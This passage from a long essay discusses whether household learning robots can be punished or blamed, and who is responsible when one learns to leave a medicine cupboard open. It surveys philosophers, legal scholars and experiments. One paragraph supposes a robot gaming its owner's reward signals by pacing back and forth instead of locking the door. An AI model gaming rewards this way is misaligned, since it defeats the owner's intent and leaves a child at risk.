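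Hart also recognised less standard cases, such as punishment in a family or a school. The owner's scolding looks a bit like one of these, because she does it deliberately and in response to a broken house rule. But nothing about it is unpleasant for the robot and, if the robot can't be to blame, there is no offender. A court could add legal authority, but it couldn't change either of these things.

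People can vent anger at something that has done nothing wrong. Someone who thumps a frozen laptop rarely believes that it deserved the blow or expects it to work better afterwards.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point out that most research on punishing machines is about either training signals or the law. They think the public probably wants something in between, a response that corrects the machine but also treats it as having done wrong.

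### Why a robot may misunderstand a scolding

The learning rule lowers the value of whatever action the robot's software connects with the penalty. If the owner discovers the accident an hour later and scolds the robot while it is bringing her the phone, a simple learner may become less likely to bring phones. If she scolds it only when it reports that the cupboard is open, it may stop reporting this but still leave the cupboard open.

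People also tend to mean something by a scolding that a simple learner can't pick up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two accounts of how people teach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In the first, a teacher chooses rewards and punishments so that a learner who maximises reward will end up behaving correctly. In the second, she uses them to communicate what she wants and expects the learner to work that out. The experiments strongly favoured the second account. An earlier paper by the same team, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found the same when people trained a virtual animal, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught the animal over time.

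The difference can lead to silly behaviour. Suppose the owner gives the robot +1 whenever it moves towards the cupboard and −0.5 whenever it moves away. These signals are clear as messages, but a robot that treats them as points to accumulate gains 0.5 every time it walks up to the cupboard and back. Locking the door would end these gains, so the robot will keep walking back and forth instead. The owner could prevent this by making the penalty at least as large as the reward, but few owners would think to check.

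A robot that treated a scolding as a message could also learn more from it. From "You left pills where a child could reach them", it could infer that it shouldn't leave bleach under the sink either, whereas a penalty of −1 applies only to what it has just done. The robot would have to work out what its owner means, which is difficult for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. But robots with language models can probably do this in easy cases, and for them an explanation may be more useful than a penalty.

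### Whether a robot can deserve to suffer

Many people think wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, even if their suffering achieves nothing else. Philosophers call this view retributivism. To deserve punishment, a robot would have to meet the conditions for blame, which the simple cupboard robot doesn't. It would also need to be able to suffer.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this second requirement central to "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow believes we owe it even to our enemies that somebody accept responsibility for their deaths, but he rejects every candidate. The programmers may have worked carefully and warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The commander didn't choose this target, and the machine can't suffer.

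Sparrow accepts that an advanced machine might have desires, which people could frustrate by confining or destroying it. But he thinks punishing it would make sense only if its suffering mattered so much that we would feel we had done something seriously wrong if it turned out to be innocent. An army would gain little by sending a machine whose suffering mattered that much to war in place of a soldier. It would also be hard to justify buying one to do housework.

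Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, replies that a robot that can't suffer could still be a proper target of punishment. Engineers could give a future robot a way to represent that it has done wrong and how seriously, and design it to revise its behaviour when criticised. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt" and thinks it could serve the same function as human guilt without feeling unpleasant. Such a robot would deserve blame within the narrow area in which it had been trained, because blame could serve its usual purpose of marking the act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.

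Cogley concedes that treatment that does no harm isn't strictly punishment, and uses "punishment*" for the robot equivalent, such as disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Human offenders may need the pain of guilt to learn. If a robot can learn without pain, that is an improvement. If we would miss the pleasure of hurting the wrongdoer, Cogley thinks this should make us doubt our reasons for punishing people.

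This argument works well against anyone who thinks suffering is useful. It's much less convincing against a retributivist, who thinks the offender deserves to suffer and needn't enjoy seeing it. Cogley's examples also fit the argument badly, because a robot can't learn from its own destruction. Machine guilt therefore gives us a reason to criticise a robot but not to destroy it.

So there is no reason to punish today's household robots on the grounds that they deserve it. Repairing a robot wouldn't give anyone what they deserve either, but if the robot deserves nothing, that is no reason to punish it as well.

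### Deterrence, reform and incapacitation

Deterrence works on someone who can foresee a punishment and wants to avoid it. The averaging robot stores one number, so it can do neither. A robot with a language model might behave differently if its instructions said that a careless robot would be scrapped, but an engineer could instead instruct it directly to lock the cupboard.

People also punish one offender to deter others. Cogley suggests that engineers could design robots to learn from the punishment of other robots. But where many robots share a model, the maker can send all of them the lesson in a software update, so the punishment adds nothing. Punishing a robot might instead deter the company that made it, since no company wants to see its product condemned in court, but a fine would do this more directly.

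It would also be perverse to give robots the capacity to suffer just so that we could deter them. Ungless and colleagues note that engineers may have to make machines averse to punishment for it to work as a deterrent, and several scholars worry that this could create real suffering.

Reform is the aim of punishment that suits robots best, as the penalty calculation shows, but repair is often better. An engineer who knows why the robot leaves the cupboard open can change the rule and test it on a hundred simulated evenings before any child visits. Penalties are more useful when nobody can find the fault, which is common with large neural networks, or when the only person around is an owner who can't program. When people reform, they usually also come to see why the act was wrong. A robot with Cogley's machine guilt would be closer to this than one that has only gone from 0.4 to −0.3.

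Incapacitation, which for people usually means prison, is easy with robots. The owner can switch the robot off, or the maker can block it from touching medicine. Neither has to blame the robot, just as a carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes without blaming the cars. Deciding what to incapacitate is harder. If the same model runs in ten thousand homes, switching off one robot protects only one household. Ungless and colleagues ask who "the accused" would be when a system is spread over many machines or exists in several versions. Switching off the cupboard robot might also leave the owner's father with nobody to bring him his painkillers at night.

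### Condemnation and the retribution gap

Punishment is also a way to tell everyone that an act was wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that this is part of what distinguishes a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. The parents and the neighbours would understand the message even if the robot didn't, whereas a silent software repair can't convey it.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze has called blame without a responsible subject "merely shouting into the void". Ungless and colleagues reply that such blame may help the people who were hurt, and may set a standard that designers follow. They have a point, but condemnation should also be accurate. A judge or the maker can say publicly that no robot should leave pills within a child's reach, without pretending that this robot knew better. A statement about only the robot leaves out everyone who decided how it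 would learn.

John Danaher described a related problem in 2016, which he called the retribution gap. People who suffer serious harm look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot isn't a fitting target for retribution, and its makers and users may have done nothing to deserve it. People will then want retribution when there is nobody they can justly punish. Unlike the responsibility gap, Danaher's gap is about what people will do with their anger when nobody is to blame.

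He doesn't conclude that we should punish robots. He worries mainly that people will scapegoat someone, perhaps a programmer who was as careful as anyone could expect. He also sees a possible benefit, since many unsatisfied demands for retribution might make people more willing to consider other grounds for punishment.

Cogley doubts that the demand for punishment would go unsatisfied, because people might be content to punish the robot. In psychological studies, people usually see robots as things that think and act but don't feel, and the more they see something as able to think and act, the more they think it deserves punishment for doing wrong. Medieval courts had pigs executed for murder and sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg. Presumably some people found this satisfying, but that is a weak reason to punish a robot.

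Other critics question whether the gap is dangerous. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, report two of their replies, that people can control their desire for retribution and that the conflict matters only if it destabilises the law. We already live with disasters that nobody deserves to be punished for. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare robots to other engineered products, such as bridges. If engineers correctly build a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years and a worse one destroys it, nobody is to blame, however much the victims' families want somebody to be. Cogley thinks the comparison fails for a machine that chooses for itself whether to stay within its limits, as a soldier does. But it suits a simple household robot quite well, provided its engineers built it with enough care.

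In "Revenge Against Robots" (2018), the legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that one purpose of punishment is to satisfy the person who was wronged, and that victims can't simply choose what will satisfy them. If the parents watched a recording of the robot walking past the open cupboard, a fine on a company in another country might leave them just as angry.

The usual objection to punishing to give people satisfaction is that it could justify hanging an innocent man to please a crowd. This objection is much weaker when the target is a robot that can't feel anything, because smashing it doesn't wrong it. Satisfaction may therefore be the best reason for doing more to the robot than repairing it, but that depends on whether the parents would feel better, and for how long. The robot may also hold the only record of what it learned and from whom, so investigators should copy that record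 before anyone destroys the robot.

### Experiments on punishing machines

Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, built a six-legged, roughly insect-shaped robot whose legs people could snap off. They told 20 participants, mostly students, that they were teaching it to walk along a marked path. When it strayed, the participants had to punish it. They scolded it twice, then shone a torch at its light sensor twice, and then broke up to three of its legs, one at a time. The robot trembled when they shone the torch and when they broke its legs. It couldn't learn, and wandered at random throughout.

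The researchers had usable video of 19 people. None refused to scold or dazzle the robot. Three refused to break a leg, and the other sixteen went on until it could no longer walk. In interviews, twelve of the 20 participants expressed sympathy for it, and eleven were reluctant to destroy something that had cost money and effort. They preferred the torch, partly because it didn't resemble anything they would do to a person. Ten people thought dazzling had improved the robot's walking, which suggests that an owner could easily believe her scolding works when it doesn't.

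Rossmy and colleagues point out that a robot that could learn would receive all three punishments as the same negative signal. The differences mattered only to the people. The study provides little evidence about whether people want to punish robots, because an experimenter told them to and urged them on when they hesitated. The design was loosely based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which 65% of participants gave a person what they believed was the maximum electric shock. In an earlier version with a Lego robot, all twenty participants went to the maximum.

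In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate how much blame and punishment a small humanoid robot deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum). The robot first told them that it had once seen a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall. It could have diverted the train, which would have killed one other miner, but it did nothing and the four died. Half the participants heard the robot tell this flatly. For the others, it looked down, its eyes turned blue, and it said that it felt guilty and ashamed. The researchers ran the study online with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and in a laboratory with another 106.

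The title gives the wrong impression of the ratings. In the American study, the average ratings were 3.13 for blame over the deaths and 2.64 for punishment. In the Dutch online study, they were 2.59 for blame and 2.18 for punishment. People in both studies gave the robot little blame and slightly less punishment. The title is based on a different result. In the online studies, a statistical model based on how far people thought the robot could think and feel helped to predict how much they would punish it, but not how much they would blame it. In the laboratory, the model predicted neither.

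Lee and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their suggestion that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel. In a further analysis of the American data, participants who thought the robot more capable of feeling wanted to punish it more. The three samples were fairly small and showed many different patterns, so it would be rash for a designer to rely on blue eyes and an apology to calm people down.

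Lima and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 3,315 Americans. Each read about a harmful offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or fully autonomous. Participants rated how much punishment the offender deserved on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. They rated machines' awareness of what they were doing at 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans. People therefore wanted some punishment for machines even though they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions.

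The participants who read about machines also rated, from −2 to 2, what punishment would achieve. The average was −0.89 for retribution and −0.75 for deterring the machine from future offences, so people mostly thought it would do neither. The average for reforming the machine was higher, at 0.55. People who thought punishment would deter the machine or give it what it deserved wanted to punish it more, but those who thought punishment would reform it did not. So people who wanted punishment were probably not just asking for a better-trained machine.

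The result held up in a smaller sample of 244 people chosen to represent the population. But participants only had to choose a number on a scale, which required no sacrifice. In an older study that Ungless and colleagues describe, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money, and they gave up part of their own reward to reduce the program's share. They later acknowledged that money meant nothing to the program. People's considered opinions about punishing machines may therefore differ from how they act when a machine has just treated them unfairly.

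None of these studies measured whether punishing a machine makes a victim feel better, which Mulligan's argument depends on. Ungless and colleagues call the possible shortfall in victims' satisfaction a "satisfaction gap", and they had found very little research on it as of March 2025. Nobody had properly tested which treatments people would accept as punishment. One team had measured blame for a self-driving car's accident partly by asking whether the engineer should be "punished" and the car "destroyed", which assumes that destroying a car is equivalent to punishing a person. Ungless and colleagues doubt that deleting a copy of a program would feel the same. They also want to know whether people would treat a robot differently from a program without a body, and whether blaming a machine leaves less blame for its makers.

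### Criminal trials for robots

Some legal scholars would put machines on trial. In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy argued that an AI system could meet the ordinary requirements of a crime, which are a prohibited act and a guilty mind, because its sensors can give it knowledge and its programming can give it a purpose. He also adapted human sentences for machines, replacing the death penalty with deletion, prison with a period out of use, and community service with work for the public.

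The adapted sentences keep the form of punishment but not the reasons for it. If a court locked the cupboard robot away for a month, the robot would come back unchanged. Its owner would be worse off, because she would have to do without it, but a judge who wanted to punish her could do so directly. People may not see deletion as a penalty either. Ungless and colleagues note research suggesting that people don't consider switching a machine off harmful in itself.

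Ying Hu's "Robot Criminals" (2019) is more selective. Hu would hold a robot criminally liable only if it can make moral decisions, act on them without immediate supervision and explain its reasons to people. The averaging robot would not qualify. For robots that do, Hu stresses condemnation and relief for victims, and also thinks a trial could help identify the people at fault and make those who deal with robots more careful. These aims avoid the odd idea of a sentence meant to hurt the robot. But an accident investigation can also identify the people at fault, without deciding whether the robot is a criminal.

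*'Hard AI Crime'* (2024) accepts that advanced AI systems might plausibly commit a prohibited act with something like intent, but identifies the principle of culpability as the main legal obstacle to punishing them. Strict retributivists hold that only culpability justifies punishment. Others think that punishment can also serve to prevent crime, but that it must never exceed what the offender is to blame for. On either view, an offender who is not to blame should not be punished, however useful the punishment would be. Anyone who wants to convict a robot must therefore either show that it can be blameworthy or give up a principle that also protects people.

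Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that convicting an AI system could express condemnation and deter other developers from building similar products. But they reject the proposal because they think its drawbacks are too great, partly because a conviction would encourage people to overestimate what such systems understand. They would rather have the law designate a "responsible person" to answer for an AI system's crimes.

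Abbott and Sarch seem to be right about household robots. Repairing a robot or withdrawing it from sale can deal with the danger, and a public finding can condemn what happened. A conviction would add only the satisfaction that Mulligan describes, and nobody yet knows how much it would provide.

### The punisher's character and the people at fault

Even if a robot can't be wronged, punishing it might be bad for the person who does it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that abusing a robot can be wrong because of the habits and character it forms in the abuser. Immanuel Kant thought something similar about cruelty to dogs. In the cupboard case, an owner who screams at her robot every evening is getting used to screaming, and may start to scream at the father and son who live with her.

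Five of Rossmy's participants worried that punishing robots might affect how people treat one another. People may also get used to punishing robots. The first time participants scolded the robot, 68% laughed, which the researchers took as a sign of stress, compared with 21% the second time. But people also relax when they repeat any unfamiliar task, and nobody checked whether the participants were harsher to other people afterwards. Ungless and colleagues add that many voice assistants sound female, so cruelty towards them could reinforce contempt for women.

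The objection applies strongly to theatrical punishments but only weakly to a training penalty. An owner who taps a sensor or calmly says "no, lock it" is, if anything, practising the patience she would need with a child rather than cruelty. This gives designers another reason to make correction dull. A robot that whimpers might discourage some people from hurting it, as Rossmy's team suggest, but it would also give a cruel owner the reaction she wants.

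The other objection is that punishing the robot lets people avoid blame. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warned in 2017 that companies could use machines with their own legal duties to protect themselves from liability. Some companies already try to avoid responsibility for their software. Air Canada did so when its chatbot misinformed a passenger, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

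Hu answers that convicting a robot needn't acquit anyone else, since courts often convict several people of the same crime. Lima's survey gives this some support. Participants who wanted to punish the machine also held its maker and others connected with it responsible, and thought they deserved punishment too. But participants rated each party separately, so they never had to choose between them. Some blame also seemed to shift when the machine was fully autonomous, as participants held a supervisor less responsible and the other people and companies involved more responsible.

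In real cases, unlike in a survey, attention and money are limited. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to encourage the parents' anger at the robot, and might offer to crush it in front of them. A court could reduce this risk by dealing with the owner and the companies before deciding what to do with the robot.

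## The moral responsibility of designers, owners and teachers

If the robot isn't to blame for leaving the medicine cupboard open, perhaps the people who built or taught it are. But people also have to meet certain conditions to deserve blame, and it may be that nobody involved does. Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines will often put us in this position. The problem is named after his paper, *The responsibility gap*.

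### Matthias's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, there are some things it does that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or controlled.
3. So it isn't fair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

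Matthias starts with ordinary machines. He thinks control passes to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. In other cases nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We wouldn't blame the technician, and society as a whole would bear the cost.

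The second step depends on how engineers build the machine. A programmer who writes every line can find the one that caused a fault. In a neural network, what the machine has learned is stored as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only test it from outside. If the machine also learns by trial and error while people are using it, earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. Some mistakes are then part of how it learns, and the maker can't remove them all without stopping the learning.

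Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, aibo, that experiments with its walk, finds that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. Sony didn't program the gallop, and the child's parents only switched the dog on. Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will sometimes do harm for which nobody is responsible.

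The simple cupboard robot is a poor example of the second step. Its habit is a single number that an engineer could read at any time, and she could predict before the robot went on sale how a month of carelessness would change it. Matthias says that engineers can inspect and correct a program that stores what it knows in readable form. His argument is much stronger for a robot whose habits are hidden in a neural network.

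### What makers can foresee

A maker may have no idea what its robot will learn in a particular home and still know that some robots will learn something dangerous. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robots, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of learning to leave medicine within a child's reach. The company should expect this in about ten homes a year. If the homes are independent, the chance that it happens in none of them is

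0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000.

Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistic is no guarantee against a machine's errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible when an error happens. He is right that the company couldn't have foreseen this accident in this house. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing who will get hurt, as a man does when he drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night.

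In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate matter. In the cupboard case, responsibility for the sale is nearly the whole issue, because the child's parents are complaining that the maker sold a robot that could unlearn a safety rule, not that it failed to predict what would happen on one particular evening.

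Some accidents would still be nobody's fault. The galloping aibo might be one, if Sony had tested it thoroughly in ordinary living rooms and never seen anything like a gallop. So there can be a responsibility gap, but it is smaller than Matthias suggests.

Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for autonomous weapons: a person of high enough rank would agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapon did. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, just as offering to serve a friend's prison sentence doesn't make you guilty of his crime. However, if a senior manager at a robot company knows that the robot will keep learning in people's homes and approves it anyway, she may deserve blame for that decision. Having to accept responsibility in advance would also give her a good reason to ask difficult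 questions before approving the robot.

Trystan Goetze's proposal relies less on blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises it as vicarious responsibility, which arises because people can be morally entangled with what others do. A mother whose son kicks a ball through a neighbour's window will probably apologise and pay for the glass, even if she couldn't have stopped him. It would be strange for her to say the window had nothing to do with her. A robot's maker could take responsibility in the same way, so that the injured child's family would have someone to deal with, whether or not anyone was at fault.

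People can share responsibility too, and sharing it doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's part. If the owner and a visiting neighbour both notice the open cupboard, and each assumes the other will close it, neither can claim to be only half to blame.

### Four gaps

Replies to Matthias, as Friedman notes in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, differ over whether such gaps exist and whether we should worry about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think part of the trouble is that people use one name for several problems. They distinguish four:

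- In a culpability gap, everyone involved has a good excuse, so nobody deserves blame. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain to one another what they did and why. The owner asks the maker why her robot stopped locking the cupboard, and the engineers don't know.
- In a public accountability gap, public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. This could happen if a health service handed out the robots but couldn't learn from the supplier how they worked.
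- In an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. An engineer might care only about how quickly the robot adapts, and consider what it learns to be the owner's business.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Explainable software would help the engineers answer the owner's question, but perhaps only after the child was in hospital. A compensation fund would pay the family without requiring anyone to explain anything or build a safer robot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to each decision.

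Meaningful human control is a proposed joint remedy with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the people and machines together to respond to the reasons that matter. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do, and that she may have to answer for it.

The cupboard robot fails the tracking condition because it responds to how often the owner locks the door, not to whether a child is staying. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because the owner doesn't know the learning rule and the engineers who do may never have thought about medicine. The company could fix this by appointing someone to approve every safety habit the robot is allowed to unlearn. That person would need the power to stop the sale, or they would only be a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly find it harder to justify blaming developers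 than managers, since developers have less say over what a company releases.

In their view, a manager can deserve blame for putting a car on the road if she knows nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. For companies, this is a good answer to Matthias, because not knowing what a machine will do excuses only someone who had no reason to suspect it.

They are less satisfied with the comparison to a well-built bridge that falls in a freak storm. Engineers broadly agree on how strong a bridge should be, but nobody has settled how much care is enough for a machine that learns. If engineers decide this alone, they set the standard for judging their own work. Courts used to let doctors largely set the standard of care in medicine, but have become less willing to do so.

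### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should welcome some responsibility gaps, although most people in this debate assume that such gaps are bad. He has in mind choices in which someone has to fail in one duty to fulfil another. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Whichever she chooses, she may feel for years that she wronged the other.

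According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They convince themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person only moves the guilt to them. A machine could sometimes spare everyone the guilt, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for what it chooses.

The owner faces a choice a little like this when her father wakes in pain at night while a child is asleep in the next room. She might be relieved to let the robot decide when to open the cupboard, but somebody still has to decide how it should weigh the old man's pain against the risk of poisoning the child. If an engineer decides, he does so for thousands of families, and his burden is no lighter than hers. Danaher acknowledges that some designs make tragic choices harder.

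Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and his argument doesn't apply to the accident itself. When nobody needs the pills, locking them away conflicts with no other duty, so the choice isn't tragic and the gap isn't welcome.

He also reports Daniel Tigard's more dismissive view that there is no gap if we can trace a harm to a person. If we can't, and the machine isn't an appropriate target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame. This is logically neat, but it doesn't help a company decide what to do before the next accident.

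### Parent, animal keeper or user of a tool

Matthias and his critics write mainly about people who make or operate machines, but the owner of the cupboard changed the robot by living with it. Three familiar relationships might show what she is responsible for.

If the robot is a tool, its owner answers for it as she would for a car. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the usual practice of holding the operator responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it doesn't. The cupboard robot was specified to copy its owner and did so, which makes her responsible under this model. That seems too harsh, because the robot, unlike a hammer, changed in response to what she did on her way to bed, and she had little reason to think that she was operating anything. The tool model also needs an operator, and the same paper points out that a system may go on running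 after its owner has died. Even if the owner only went into hospital for a month, the robot would keep her bad habit with nobody in charge of it.

In the second model, the owner is like the keeper of a dog. The keeper doesn't control each bite, but she chose to have the dog, trains it, and can put it on a lead. How much we blame her depends largely on what she knew. If the dog has already snapped at someone, she has to take more care. On this model, the owner isn't to blame for failing to predict the robot's first lapse. But once she has found the cupboard open a few times on nights when the robot should have locked it, she ought to lock it herself and find out what has gone wrong. The model also fits accidental teaching, since many people have taught a dog to beg without meaning to.

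The comparison with dogs fails because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog can learn, but few people know this about a robot. A breeder also can't change a dog's temperament overnight after selling it, whereas a manufacturer can change a robot's behaviour overnight with a software update. The owner may find that the robot behaves differently the next morning.

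If the owner is more like a parent, her example matters as much as her instructions. A mother who tells her children to lock the cupboard but leaves it open herself has only partly done her job. But parents gradually hand over responsibility. Nobody blames an eighty-year-old woman when her fifty-year-old son leaves his pills lying about. If a robot never became able to answer for itself, its owner would remain responsible for as long as she had it. Parents also owe their children a good upbringing for the children's own sake, while the owner bought the robot to save herself work. It would be a lot to ask her to behave well every evening just to set it an example.

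The animal model is the best account of an owner's responsibility because it bases her blame on what she could have noticed. The model needs one large change, because a robot's designer, unlike a dog breeder, keeps some control over every robot sold.

### Deliberate, careless and unwitting teaching

A teacher's responsibility depends more on what she knew than on how much she taught, although the European Parliament proposed in 2017 that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of the training. Suppose the owner's teenage son wants the pills, and deliberately leaves the cupboard open every night until the robot stops locking it. He foresaw the result and caused it, so there is no responsibility gap, just as there is none when someone sets a trap and leaves. The maker may also be to blame if a teenager could do this in a week, as Microsoft arguably was for leaving its chatbot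 Tay open to the people who corrupted it.

A careless teacher knows that the robot learns from her but doesn't bother about it, while an unwitting teacher doesn't know and couldn't reasonably have known. Which of these the owner is depends largely on how clearly the maker warned her. If a message during set-up told her that the robot would copy how often she locked things, she was careless. If the only warning was on page 140 of the manual, she was probably unwitting, and more of the blame belongs to whoever put it there.

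She may also have had an innocent reason to stop. Why should she get up to lock a cupboard when she owns a robot that does it? Suppose she trusts the robot completely after ninety good evenings and never locks the cupboard herself again. Under the rule given at the start, the robot's estimate falls by a tenth every evening:

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

After seven evenings it is below one half, and the robot stops. The robot has wrongly treated her trust as a change of mind. It would be unfair to call this careless teaching, and an engineer could have found the problem with simple arithmetic.

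Whatever kind of teacher she was, she also left pills where a visiting child could reach them, and we can judge that without a theory about robots. If she believed the robot was still locking up, she trusted it too much, which is a fairly small fault. If she saw the open door and went to bed anyway, she did something much worse, and what the robot had learned from her hardly matters.

If robots in different homes share a model, each robot learns partly from people in other homes. It makes no sense to blame a person when her lapse in teaching affects how a robot behaves in a stranger's home, because she knows nothing about what happens there and can't do anything about it. Only the company that combines the lessons can check them.

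### Whether a careless teacher may blame her pupil

Suppose the owner comes downstairs, finds the cupboard open and angrily asks the robot how it could be so stupid. She left it open herself on five of the last seven evenings, so most of us would feel that she is in no position to complain. That would matter if she were talking to her son, or to a robot that could be blameworthy. It hardly matters with the simple robot, which isn't blameworthy and whose software records the same −1 whoever taps the sensor.

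In 2010 the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued that a hypocrite wrongs the person she blames. She protects herself from blame while refusing that protection to someone who did the same thing, so she treats her own interests as more important than his. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argued in 2018 that she also loses her right to blame him. They think this right depends on the moral equality of persons. Someone who is disposed to blame others but not herself for the same kind of fault, without good reason, rejects that equality.

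On either view, merely having the fault doesn't make the owner a hypocrite. Weak-willed people often blame themselves more than anyone else does. She can still criticise her son if she tells him that they have both let things slide and that she is ashamed of it.

Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that even a hypocrite can have the standing to blame. A hypocrite's criticism may be accurate, as when a father who smokes tells his child not to. It may also do what blame is supposed to do, such as showing the wrongdoer and everyone else that the act matters. The hypocrisy is a separate fault, for which other people can criticise the hypocrite.

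Bell's view is more plausible when someone is in danger. The son ought to lock the cupboard whoever tells him to, and he can't excuse himself by pointing to his mother. But the owner has a further problem, because she caused the robot's fault as well as sharing it. In 2006 the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished these two ways of undermining a critic: replying that she does the same thing, and replying that she helped to bring it about.

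Both replies apply to the companies. Suppose the maker set the robot's learning speed without testing what a lapse would do, and then tells journalists that the owner was careless. She may have been, but if Fritz and Miller's argument applies to companies, the maker has no right to blame her until it admits its own carelessness.

### What designers owe to owners

Makers can foresee that owners will lapse, so they have duties before anyone buys a robot, including a duty to limit what an owner can teach it. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) reports what Winfield and Vanderelst concluded after turning a helpful robot into a hostile one. They warned against ethical settings that users can adjust, since a user or a support engineer may choose a harmful one by mistake or on purpose. They thought the best protection was to have no such settings. The cupboard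 robot has one, though it doesn't look like a setting, and its owner adjusts it whenever she goes to bed without locking up.

A completely fixed rule could leave her father without his painkillers. It would be better to let the robot learn freely only in the safe direction. It could learn from the owner's behaviour to lock the cupboard earlier, but it would need an explicit instruction to lock it less often. She could then tell it to open the cupboard for her father at night. The robot might sometimes lock the cupboard needlessly, but such a false alarm usually does little harm. One of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural clinics, has a similar bias. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer.

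The robot could also ask the owner whether she still wants the cupboard locked. In the original case, where she leaves it open five evenings out of seven, the robot's estimate will on average fall below 0.8 after about four evenings. If it asked her then, about eight evenings before it would otherwise have stopped locking it, she would say yes and also find out that the robot had been learning from her.

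Makers should keep records of what each robot learned, when, and from whom. Without these records, nobody could tell whether the robot had learned from the owner's lapse, from her son's trick or from another family through a software update, and a different person might be responsible in each case. But a complete diary of the household's evenings would seriously invade its privacy, since it would include every night the father needed his pills. A short log of changes in the robot's habits and their causes should usually be enough.

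Guarding against malicious teachers takes other precautions. A maker can restrict who may change a safety habit, so that a visitor or a teenager can't. Against hackers, Winfield and Vanderelst suggest encrypting the robot's ethical rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server and work without them if the check fails. The second approach would be risky for the cupboard robot, because an internet failure might leave the pills unguarded. A safer fallback would be a simple rule to keep the door locked, with a key for the adults.

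Robohub also reports that Winfield had become doubtful about giving ethical rules to machines such as driverless cars. In his experiment with Vanderelst, changing the sign of a single value turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one, so a hacker who found that value could easily do the same. Winfield and Vanderelst still conclude that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour. Anyone who teaches the cupboard robot should therefore be able to assume that its maker has considered malicious attacks, because an ordinary household can't be expected to.

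### How people divide the blame

People don't always blame those who deserve it. In an experiment Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds reported in 2006, participants gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and their fellow participants less. When the robot explained what it was doing, participants blamed one another less but didn't blame the robot any less.

Later results are mixed. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a study in which participants blamed a robot almost as much as a person when it was presented as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when it was presented as non-autonomous. In another study, however, participants held a partner more responsible when they thought it had less agency, meaning the ability to reason and to control what it does. A company that advertises its robot as independent might therefore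 escape some blame, but it can't rely on this.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame for it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, fits this description. An Uber test car drove itself into her after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the woman supervising from behind the wheel, and not the company. She did have a duty to watch the road, and reports said she had been looking at her phone, but other people had decided to rely on a single supervisor in a boring job.

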